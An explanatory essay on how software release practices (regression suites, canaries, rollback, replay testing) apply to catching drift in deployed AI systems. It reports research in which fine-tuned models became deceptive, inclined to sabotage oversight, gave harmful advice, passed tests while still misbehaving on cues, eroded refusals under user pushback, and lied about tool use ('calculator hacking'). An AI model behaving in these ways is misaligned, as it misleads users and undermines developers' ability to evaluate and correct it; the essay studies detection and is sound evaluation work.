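# Regression tests, canary releases and rollback as ways to correct drift in AI systems

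## How software teams catch bad changes, and what drift in an AI system is

Software teams use regression tests, canary releases and rollback to keep a faulty change from reaching all their users, and to undo it if it does. They re-run a fixed set of tests on every new version (regression tests), give the version to a small share of users before widening the release in steps (a canary release), and put the old version back if something breaks (rollback). Companies that run AI systems use many of the same methods, but the way an AI system tends to behave can also change after release without anyone intending it. The developer still has the earlier version and can go back to it, which is one reason for optimism. How useful this is depends on how the software methods work and the assumptions behind them.

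### The release pipeline

Changes cause most of the trouble in running software. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company ships its programs, most of its incidents start when it pushes a new program or configuration. Teams therefore put a series of checks, called the release pipeline, between a programmer's edit and the users.

A hypothetical online shop in New York gets 20,000 orders a day. A programmer tidies up the address form so that it refuses any order without a postcode. Hong Kong has no postcodes, and 2 percent of the shop's orders go there. The new version rejects those orders, which the old version accepted. A bug like this, where a change breaks something that used to work, is called a regression.

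**Code change and build.** The programmer sends the edit to the shared copy of the code. A server then automatically builds the program (turns the source code into something that runs) and starts the tests. Programmers call this continuous integration. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) describes its purpose as detecting errors as quickly as possible each time someone's work joins the rest. Another guide titled *Continuous Integration*, on the Continuous Delivery website, gives three criteria for whether a team really practices it: all engineers push code to the main branch daily, every push starts the tests, and someone usually repairs a broken build within ten minutes. Google also wants each release to be small, because a small release is easier to undo. The shop's build succeeds because the code itself is valid.

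A **regression suite** is the fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. Each test gives the program an input, and an oracle, which can be an exact answer, a rule or a person, decides whether the output is right. The shop's suite tries addresses from thirty countries but none from Hong Kong, so the new version passes. The fault is in the requirement that every address must have a postcode, and no test checks whether a requirement fits the real world. In *Spec bugs*, Yoav Hollander (2025) calls this kind of fault a spec bug, which he defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". Hollander is chief technology officer of Foretellix, a company that helps others test self-driving vehicles.

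**Canary.** The team now sends 5 percent of traffic to the new version for an hour. This share is the canary, and the rest, which stays on the old version, is the control. The canary runs at three in the afternoon in New York, which is the middle of the night in Hong Kong. Orders fail at the same rate in both groups, so the team continues the release.

In a **staged rollout**, the team widens the release in steps, with a decision before each. It goes to 25 percent and stays there overnight. This wait, called a soak period, gives slow faults time to appear. *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls it bake time and lists skipping it among common mistakes. Steps can also follow geography. According to AWS's *Implement change*, one of the company's most important rules for its own releases is to avoid touching several Availability Zones (separate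 groups of data centres) in a region at the same time.

**Monitoring and rollback.** Overnight, customers in Hong Kong start placing orders. Failed orders climb to 4 percent on the new version while staying at 1 percent on the old one. Once that gap passes a set limit, the release software performs a rollback, replacing the current version with the earlier one. The shop has lost a few dozen orders, but would have lost 400 a day if the team had released the new version to everyone at once. If the programmer had put the new check behind a feature flag, a setting that turns one function on or off, the team could have switched it off and kept the rest of the release. In the morning someone adds a Hong Kong address to the regression suite.

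### How a released AI system comes to behave differently

Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models. A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes four usual steps: the developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. While the weights stay frozen, the model does not learn from its conversations with users, and users get the same model that evaluators tested.

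This lasts until the developer releases a new checkpoint. That is the closest equivalent to an ordinary software release, but a programmer edits particular lines, while training adjusts numerical weights throughout the model, so work on one behaviour can disturb another. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples) often weakens safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless. Examples with large gradients, which call for the biggest adjustments to the weights, did more of the damage and pushed the model back towards its state before safety training. Examples with moderate gradients taught the new task with little harm to safety behaviour.

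Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, hypothesise that the long early phase of training establishes a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that later safety training moves the model only a short way from it. Any further fine-tuning can then pull the model back towards the old pattern. If they are right, a developer who fine-tunes a model only on tax law may still get a slightly less cautious model.

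When a model trains on user feedback, release and training are no longer separate stages. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its users have a model that nobody has evaluated. According to the essay, the leading models are still some way from learning like this at scale, though Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains on live users. In a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) warned that much of AI evaluation and alignment stops working once models keep changing, because many of the techniques assume a static model.

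Developers also have less control over what such a system learns. Before release, they can choose the training material and remove tasks that reward bad conduct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that nobody selects what the system learns from in daily use that way, and compares the effect to that of billable hours, which can make people less honest about how they spend their time.

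An AI system's behaviour can change without any change to its weights if it has memory, meaning information that it stores in one session and reads in a later one. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) contrasts a note about which folder reports go in, which makes an agent more useful and changes little else, with a stored conclusion that some AI systems count as people, which could alter how the agent applies every instruction about being helpful, harmless and honest to people. Herd expects that such changes could come slowly or quickly. If the memory is text, and limited in how far it can move the system from what the developer tested, people can read it and remove it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* rates the risks as much more severe where updates are unbounded and nobody can read them.

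That leaves the harness, the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), the tools, the handling of context and the settings. Editing the harness is like pushing a configuration change in ordinary software. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes changing the system prompt as now a widespread way to fix failures found after release, so a change made to fix one behaviour may disrupt another.

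### One bad step and slow drift

In the shop, each Hong Kong order either goes through or fails. Much of what matters in an AI system is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, which shows up only as a rate over many cases. One wrongly granted request proves little, since the old version may have granted a few as well.

Drift is a change in how a deployed AI system tends to behave that its developers did not intend. It can happen in one step, as when a new checkpoint refuses far fewer dangerous requests than the last one. This is a regression much like the shop's, and comparing the two versions has a fair chance of exposing it.

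Slow drift is harder to see. The Oxford essay gives a good example, which it calls "refusal erosion". When CodeBot declines a request, users sometimes push back by saying they are security professionals who need the code for an authorised test. Many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that giving way after pushback usually ends well, and over thousands of conversations its threshold for refusing rises without any attack or new release.

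A test that compares each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose an assistant refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and that rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. A weekly check that allows a difference of one point from the previous week's version would pass every time, even though the refusal rate would be below 88 percent after a year.

### The argument that drift is correctable

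Misalignment, in the sense that matters here, is the failure of an AI system to do reliably what the people responsible for it intend. The claim at issue is that drift after deployment is easier to correct than misalignment present from the start. It rests on three premises:

1. An earlier, better-behaved version exists.
2. The developer can measure how the present version differs from it.
3. The change is gradual enough for someone to catch it before serious harm.

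A system that was misaligned from the start has no good version to roll back to, and comparing it with its earlier versions would not reveal the problem. This argument is reconstructed from parts that several authors supply, usually while making a different point.

Alex Mallen comes closest in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The essay is about bad values that pass from one running copy of an AI to others through long-term memory. Mallen observes that the AI in this case did not start out badly misaligned, so the developer can enlist its help against the problem and can nearly always reset it to its initial state. But the essay mainly warns that the spread could be gradual or sudden, and that it may depend on such a long chain of stored memories that auditors cannot recreate it before release.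 Mallen also called the risk speculative at the time because clear examples were lacking.

Hollander makes the best case for gradualness in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026). He argues that strategic deception cannot easily appear fully formed, because a system has to learn it bit by bit and is easier to catch when it has only partly learned it. He would therefore restore a series of earlier snapshots and search them for precursors, such as a small gap appearing, then growing, between how the system behaves under evaluation and how it behaves elsewhere. He does not count strategic deception itself as bug-like, because the usual find-and-fix methods stop working once a system adapts to the tests.

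A month later, in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), Hollander turned the idea into a "rewind-fix-check loop". V&V stands for verification and validation, which means checking a product against its requirements and its purpose. In the loop, the developer goes back to the point where training went wrong, tries something better, tests it under severe pressure and repeats until the result is good enough. Hollander thinks improving a mostly aligned model is like safety testing, while defending against one that is already unaligned is extremely hard and more like security work, where the opponent may cheat. He presents this as reasoning by analogy from chips and self-driving cars. The loop also requires the developer to have tested well all along, because otherwise they can't reliably tell which checkpoint was the last good one.

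Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model repeatedly during fine-tuning, rewinding as far as necessary when warning signs appear, and trying again, with monitoring after release as a further chance to catch problems. This plan covers misalignment from any source. If a developer can rewind a training run that went wrong before release, then drift is not the only kind of misalignment that can be corrected by returning to an earlier version. The plan depends on detection being tractable, and the essay notes that each round of catching, adjusting and retraining also selects slightly for misaligned models that the tests miss. With many good and varied tests, thousands of rounds might do no real harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many.

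Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes the disputed claim that misalignment spreading during deployment is the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers, though still quite unlikely with current systems. A model that turns bad in use doesn't have to get through most of its training and auditing unnoticed, as a model deceptive from the start would, because the bad tendency may be too rare before release, or too dependent on real-world tasks, for any test to bring it out. This is compatible with Mallen's point about resetting. A developer may be able to restore the old version but not know when to, so correcting the drift depends mostly on measurement and on how fast the model changes.

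### Eight assumptions behind the software methods

1. A specification says what counts as failure.
2. The team can trace the effects of a change.
3. The thing under test does not react to the test.
4. Failures give off a signal, such as an error code or a lost order.
5. A small share of users represents the rest.
6. Harm stays within that share and shows before the next step.
7. The released version stays as released.
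8. Restoring the old version restores the old behaviour.

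## Regression tests when the specification is vague

A regression suite depends on the first two of these assumptions, that developers can specify what counts as a failure and can trace the effects of a change. Both mostly held in the online shop. A form either accepts a Hong Kong address or it doesn't, and a programmer who edits the form can look up which other parts of the program use it. Both assumptions are weaker for an AI system, so developers have had to find substitutes.

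### Continuous integration, step by step

Suppose the shop's programmer fixes the postcode bug.

1. The programmer sends the edit to the shared code, which starts the regression suite.
2. The oracle judges each output. For the new Hong Kong address, the right answer is an accepted order.
3. If a single test fails, the server blocks the merge, which means it keeps the edit out of the version that everyone works from. The programmer repairs the edit and tries again.
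4. The Hong Kong test stays for good. If someone breaks the form in the same way three years later, the suite will catch it within minutes.

Over time the suite becomes a record of mistakes the team has already made, so it is good at stopping old bugs from coming back but much worse at finding new kinds.

A large program can have so many tests that running them all takes hours. Test selection reduces the work by running only the tests that an edit could affect. The build software keeps a map of which parts of the program use which others, and uses it to find everything that depends on the edited file. An edit to the address form triggers the tests for the form, for the checkout that uses it and for the delivery labels. It doesn't trigger the tests for product photos, because they don't depend on the form. This is safe as long as the map is complete.

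Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The result may depend on how fast another computer responds, or on which test ran before. Teams usually run such a test again, and set it aside for repair if its results keep changing. Otherwise people get used to ignoring failures, including real ones.

With language models, nearly every test is flaky in this sense, because a model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely piece, but the output can still vary. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, had a range of models write the same small program repeatedly at temperature zero. Mistral Medium produced 50 different programs in 50 runs, and all 50 worked. A test that compared each program's text with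 the previous version would have failed every time, although a test that ran the program would have passed.

The rule that one failure blocks the merge also stops being useful. If a model passes each of 100 tests 99 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it will pass all 100 in about 37 percent of runs. Developers therefore have to set a maximum failure rate and decide how large a change in that rate matters.

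### Graders

Some AI tasks, such as arithmetic, still have an exact oracle because each answer is either right or wrong. But a question about a failing marriage has no single right reply, and requirements such as "be kind but honest" leave a lot open. A requirement can't block a release until someone turns it into a test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) before a 2025 update that it had to withdraw. Anthropic did run tests on a system-prompt line, which passed them but caused trouble after release.

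When a test has no exact answer to check against, developers usually use a grader, a person or model that labels outputs as acceptable or not. A model grader scores each output by following the developer's instructions, and any score below a cut-off counts as a failure. The instructions, the cut-off and the grader itself become part of the specification.

A grader can score consistently and still disagree with another grader. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had two models score the same 100 texts for how well-behaved they were. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When one of the models scored texts a second time, it gave the same score 94 percent of the time.

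The cut-off can matter a lot too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the grader gave 2,100 responses only ten different scores, all multiples of five. With the cut-off at 30, the failure rate was close to a count of how often the grader gave one particular score. The average score was a steadier measure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is more reassuring. It recalculated the failure rates from about 509,000 scored responses at five cut-offs between 20 and 40. In more than 96 percent of the 75 training runs it compared, the failure rate moved in the same direction at all five cut-offs. A regression suite mostly needs to detect the direction of change, so an imperfect grader may be good enough, provided that the same grader scores both versions.

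### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test can be used when the tester doesn't know the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it did. For example, a spam filter that blocks a message offering a free iPhone should also block the same message offering a free smartphone, and the tester can check this without defining spam. A similar test could work for sycophancy. A tester could ask a chatbot to assess a business plan, first as the user's own and then as a competitor's. If the assessment depends on whose plan it is, something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know how good the plan is.

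*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) adds metamorphic tests to continuous integration for classifiers, models that sort text into fixed categories. The tool gives the old and new versions the same pairs of inputs, one original and one altered. It keeps only the pairs whose original both versions classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't distort the comparison. It then measures how often each version's two outputs have the expected relation. The build fails if this rate drops by more than a set amount from the old version to the new one on a relation the team has marked as serious.

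A test of the tool on four successive versions of a model from the BERT family, an older and smaller kind of language model, produced 27 reports and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, a developer looking only at accuracy would have seen a large improvement, because retraining raised it from 46 to 73 percent on a task where the model had to judge how two sentences relate logically. Extra spaces in the text should not affect that judgment, but the share of cases where the model passed this check fell from 69 to 45 percent, over 7,513 examples.

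All 16 flags came from surface changes of this kind, such as spaces, capital letters and typing errors, where people can easily agree that the answer should stay the same. Someone still has to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and that is harder for a chatbot than for a classifier with three possible answers. The tool can also miss a gradual decline, because each version the team accepts becomes the new baseline. A series of drops, each just under the limit, would pass, like the slowly falling refusal rate described earlier. To catch this, a team can also compare each release with an anchor version, an earlier version that stays fixed.

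### Small changes with distant effects

To choose which tests to run after a change, engineers need to know everything the change can affect. Nobody knows this for changes to a model's weights. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, is the best-known evidence of how much this matters.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. They discovered that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

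*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original study's controls, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. One theory is that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply.

The measured size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even the lower rate would be serious in a product with millions of users. A developer who selected tests by topic would have run the programming tests and skipped the questions that revealed the problem.

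Later studies found the effect in more settings, but not all. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for certain answers instead of being shown examples. When they trained on real coding tasks that a model could cheat at, they found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

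Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts and comparing each model with a copy they had trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models tested, perhaps because the advice was much closer to what the prompts measured.

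Checking the training data for harmful material does not rule out the effect. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on two sets of harmless preferences, one about aesthetics and one about toilet humour. The standard test counted 5.88 and 4.52 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned, about the same share as another team found after training on insecure code.

A change in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model eight examples of bad financial advice and then asked it other questions. Of the scored responses, 32.4 percent were misaligned when the examples were presented as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 0.7 percent when the same text was presented as documents. Someone editing a harness could easily make this kind of formatting change without thinking of it as a change in content.

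A single overall score also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ widely in which kinds had changed. For example, one might have become more deceptive and another more willing to give dangerous instructions.

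Without a way to tell which tests a change could affect, the safest option is to run the whole suite on every new checkpoint, including tests with no visible link to the change. This takes more compute than running selected tests, and it finds only the side effects that somebody thought to test for.

Several of these teams also tested whether the damage could be undone. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even quicker recovery. Their model behaved well again after about 40 good examples, and it stayed that way when they repeated the bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned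 again. They tested only one model, but a developer who relied on the first result would have greatly overestimated how robust the repair was.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint worked fairly well in the insecure-code experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps during training. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected training runs, the team could pick a checkpoint with at least 90 percent of the skill and no measurable misalignment. With medical advice this was never possible, because the misalignment appeared together with the skill. I take this as decent support for the idea that rolling back to an earlier version can correct drift, but the team knew which checkpoint to pick only because it had tested behaviour unrelated to code.

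### Better on average, worse in particular cases

Even a full suite can mislead a developer who looks only at the total score. Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 test items right and a new one gets 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The old version got 900 items right. The new version gets 40 of those wrong, but it also gets 60 right that the old version got wrong. Each of the 40 is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct items that the new version gets wrong, which here is 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4 percent. The developer may accept the trade if the 40 are scattered trivia questions, but shouldn't release the new version if they are most of the questions about drug doses.

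Real updates can do much worse than this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models, in five pairs, on six benchmarks. Negative flip rates ranged from 2.6 to 55.2 percent. The highest came from an update to a Mistral model, which failed 248 of the 449 hard maths problems that its predecessor had solved, even though its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Each version answered each question only once, so some flips probably reflect lucky guesses by the old version that the new one didn't repeat.

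Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a developer could predict flips while the new version is running. As predictors, they tested the new version's confidence in its answer and several measures of how differently the two versions treat the same text. On one multiple-choice benchmark, among questions the old version had got right, confidence ranked a flipped question as riskier than an unflipped one 82 to 85 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In live use, though, nobody knows which questions the old version would get right, and on the full set of questions the figure dropped to between 59 and 63 percent. Comparing the two versions helped more often with code and harder maths, but the best measure varied from update to update.

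They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old version. In three test cases, the better of two signals caught between 29 and 40 percent of the flips. Overall accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right, so predicting flips can't yet replace testing for them.

A model's habits sometimes reverse completely between versions. A doctest is a small example in a Python function's documentation that a programmer can run as a test. Jacopin gave Claude models a prompt that included doctests and checked whether the code they wrote still contained them. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. In Rust, another programming language, three versions of the larger Claude Opus wrote working code but left out all 28 tests, until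 Opus 4.6 kept them. Jacopin used only one programming task, so the pattern may be less clear on others. But a suite that only checked whether the code worked would have missed the change, and users who upgraded would have lost some of their own regression tests. Once somebody notices the change, a test for it is easy to write and has an exact answer.

### How many test items a suite needs

Suppose a version gives acceptable answers 70 percent of the time, and the developer wants to notice if the next one drops to 67 percent. With a separate random set of items for each version, the number needed per version is roughly

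n ≈ 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The factor 7.85 comes from the common choices of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of this size (80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many items.

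Pairing, which means giving both versions the same items, usually saves a lot. Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, and only the flips carry information. The formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of items that flip either way) ÷ 0.03².

If 5 percent of the items go from pass to fail in the new version and 2 percent go from fail to pass, 7 percent change result and about 610 items are enough. If 10 percent go from pass to fail and 7 percent go from fail to pass, the developer needs about 1,480. The saving from testing both versions on the same items disappears if the versions' successes are unrelated, since about 43 percent of items would then change result.

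With these numbers, slow drift takes many test items to detect from one week to the next. For the assistant whose refusal rate starts at 98 percent and falls by 0.2 points a week, reliably detecting one week's fall would take about 81,000 dangerous requests per version, if each version is tested on a separate set. After ten weeks, the refusal rate is 2 points below the starting version's, and detecting that gap would take about 1,140 requests per version. Comparing against an anchor version therefore makes small, steady drift detectable with far fewer requests, but later.

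### Why a reused suite loses value

A suite also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. If 100 candidate versions would all get 70 percent right in the long run, and chance affects each score separately, the highest score on a suite of 1,000 items will be about 73.6 percent. A team that picks the top scorer will think it has made progress, but that version just happens to suit those 1,000 items. The same thing happens more slowly when a team repeatedly makes a change, checks the score and keeps the change if the score rises.

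Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015 called the reusable holdout. The developer works freely with one set of data and can consult a second, hidden set only through a program. If the two sets give nearly the same score, the program returns the score from the first set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If the scores differ by more than a certain amount, it returns the hidden score plus a little random noise. The hidden set then stays useful for many more questions than it would if the developer saw every exact score.

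Renggli and colleagues applied similar thinking to continuous integration in 2019 with a tool called ease.ml/ci. Developers state their condition for accepting a version, such as an improvement of at least two points, and how many versions they plan to test. The tool calculates how many labelled items this requires and alerts them when the items need replacing. If developers see each result and react to it, the suite has to be large enough to guard against every possible sequence of passes and failures, and 32 versions can produce more than four billion. The number of items needed then grows roughly in step with the number of versions. It grows far more slowly if developers don't see the results.

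Training on the suite is worse than reusing it, because training adjusts the weights to fit the test items, while a developer who only looks at scores learns a little about the items each time. Training on it is tempting because adding the failing prompt to the training data is the obvious way to fix a failure. The model may then answer that prompt well while the disposition behind the failure stays the same. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when certain cues appeared in the context. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could also pass the tests and still misbehave.

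The rule of adding a test for every fixed bug therefore needs to change. When a failure appears, the developer can write many variations on it, train on some and keep the others only for testing. Writing new variations from time to time also helps, but the new scores are harder to compare with older ones unless the developer also tests the anchor version on the new items.

### When the grader changes

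A model grader can also be updated. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept a grader's instructions fixed and changed only the model. The grader rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and human labels served as the right answers. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o Mini matched the human label 55.8 percent of the time, and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it 35.6 percent of the time. But with different instructions, which broke the judgement into a series of smaller questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0 to 45.1 percent.

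Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0 percent for the first set of instructions. They describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but it must be a share of all judgements. The older model was right a little under 60 percent of the time, so losing 28 percent of its correct judgements could lower agreement by only about 16 points, and agreement fell by about 21. If the rate is a share of all judgements, the new grader got nearly half of the formerly correct judgements wrong. Smaller updates had much lower regression rates, such as 2.3 percent between two recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

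If a company replaces its grader between testing the old version and testing the new one, a change in the score may come entirely from the grader, or the new grader may hide a real regression. The simplest protection is to save every version's outputs. Before switching graders, the team can run both on the same saved outputs, check both against a human-labelled set, and have the new grader rescore the anchor version. If the old grader is no longer available, the human labels are the only fixed reference left.

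## Replaying real conversations through a new version

A regression suite misses whatever nobody thought to test, such as the online shop's Hong Kong addresses. Software teams can cover some of these cases by running a new version on real users' requests before any user depends on its answers.

### Shadow testing in software

In a shadow test, the team sends copies of live requests to the new version while the old version still answers the users. Only the team sees what the new version returns. In the online shop, copies of real Hong Kong orders would have reached the new address form within a day, and the team would have seen the form reject them without the shop losing an order. A replay test does the same with recorded requests, so the team can repeat it whenever it likes.

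Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a tool from Twitter that compares the old and new versions' answers. Its premise is that a team can treat two programs as equivalent if they give similar answers to a large and varied enough set of requests. Some answers differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp, so Diffy also sends each request to a second copy of the old version and treats any differences between the two old copies' answers as noise.

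Replay works only when the same request should get the same answer. According to *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, Netflix could not replay requests whose results change each time. It also could not use replay to check caching or the logging of user activity, so it compared groups of real users for those.

Copied traffic also misses risks in systems that keep state, meaning stored information that earlier requests have changed. In Google's example, two versions share a cache, a store of recent results. The doubled traffic fills the cache and makes the new version look faster than it would be alone. If the shop's shadow version could charge credit cards, it would charge every customer a second time.

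Because a chatbot's wording varies from run to run, a developer compares how often each version misbehaves, not the replies word for word.

### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a replay test of this kind called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, divides it into five steps. Suppose a user has been planning a trip to Lisbon with ChatGPT and asks which museums are open on Mondays.

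1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply. The Lisbon conversation now ends with the question about museums.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate, the model that the developer wants to release, writes the next reply. It might claim to have looked up the opening hours when it hadn't.
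3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** The developer adds anything new to its list and fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. If 20 in 100,000 replies claim a search that never happened, the forecast for live use is 20 per 100,000.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the rates with the forecasts.

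The team used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer and were released between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying details. The team left out enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the rates mostly describe ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

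GPT-5.4 was the strictest test, because the team made its forecasts for the earlier releases with hindsight. The team registered a set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the live results, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. The new forecasts did, however, come too late to inform the launch.

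### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
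|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive. The rate tripled between the two models, and replay predicted almost exactly that.

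The team also compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It tested how well each method predicted whether a given kind of harmful content would become more or less common. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the measured failure rate was zero for every model and so couldn't show a change.

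But a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after release. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, replay predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is about what chance would produce. Some of those rates barely moved, so there was little to predict. Still, slow drift consists of small changes, and on this evidence replay can't reliably detect them from one release to the next.

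The team also compared replay with the assumption that every rate stays where it was under the previous model. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its better forecast for lying about tools. Replay had looked somewhat better overall, though not significantly so, until the team found that it had miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates.

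Forecasts of a big change sometimes got the direction wrong. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. The live rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories and in the opposite direction in three.

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, gave the method both its best result and its worst. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed older conversations through that model, it found that its automated audit would have exposed the problem before release. This is a single success, shown in hindsight and on a fairly common fault, because the team knows of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across these releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was that the behaviour would almost disappear, but its live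 rate more than tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

### Simulation error and shifts in what users ask

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product or because users start asking for different things. To separate the two, the team waited until users had held real conversations with GPT-5.4, then replayed those conversations through the same model. Because the inputs came from GPT-5.4's own users, any gap between the replayed and live rates came from the simulation. The gap between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, came from the shift in inputs.

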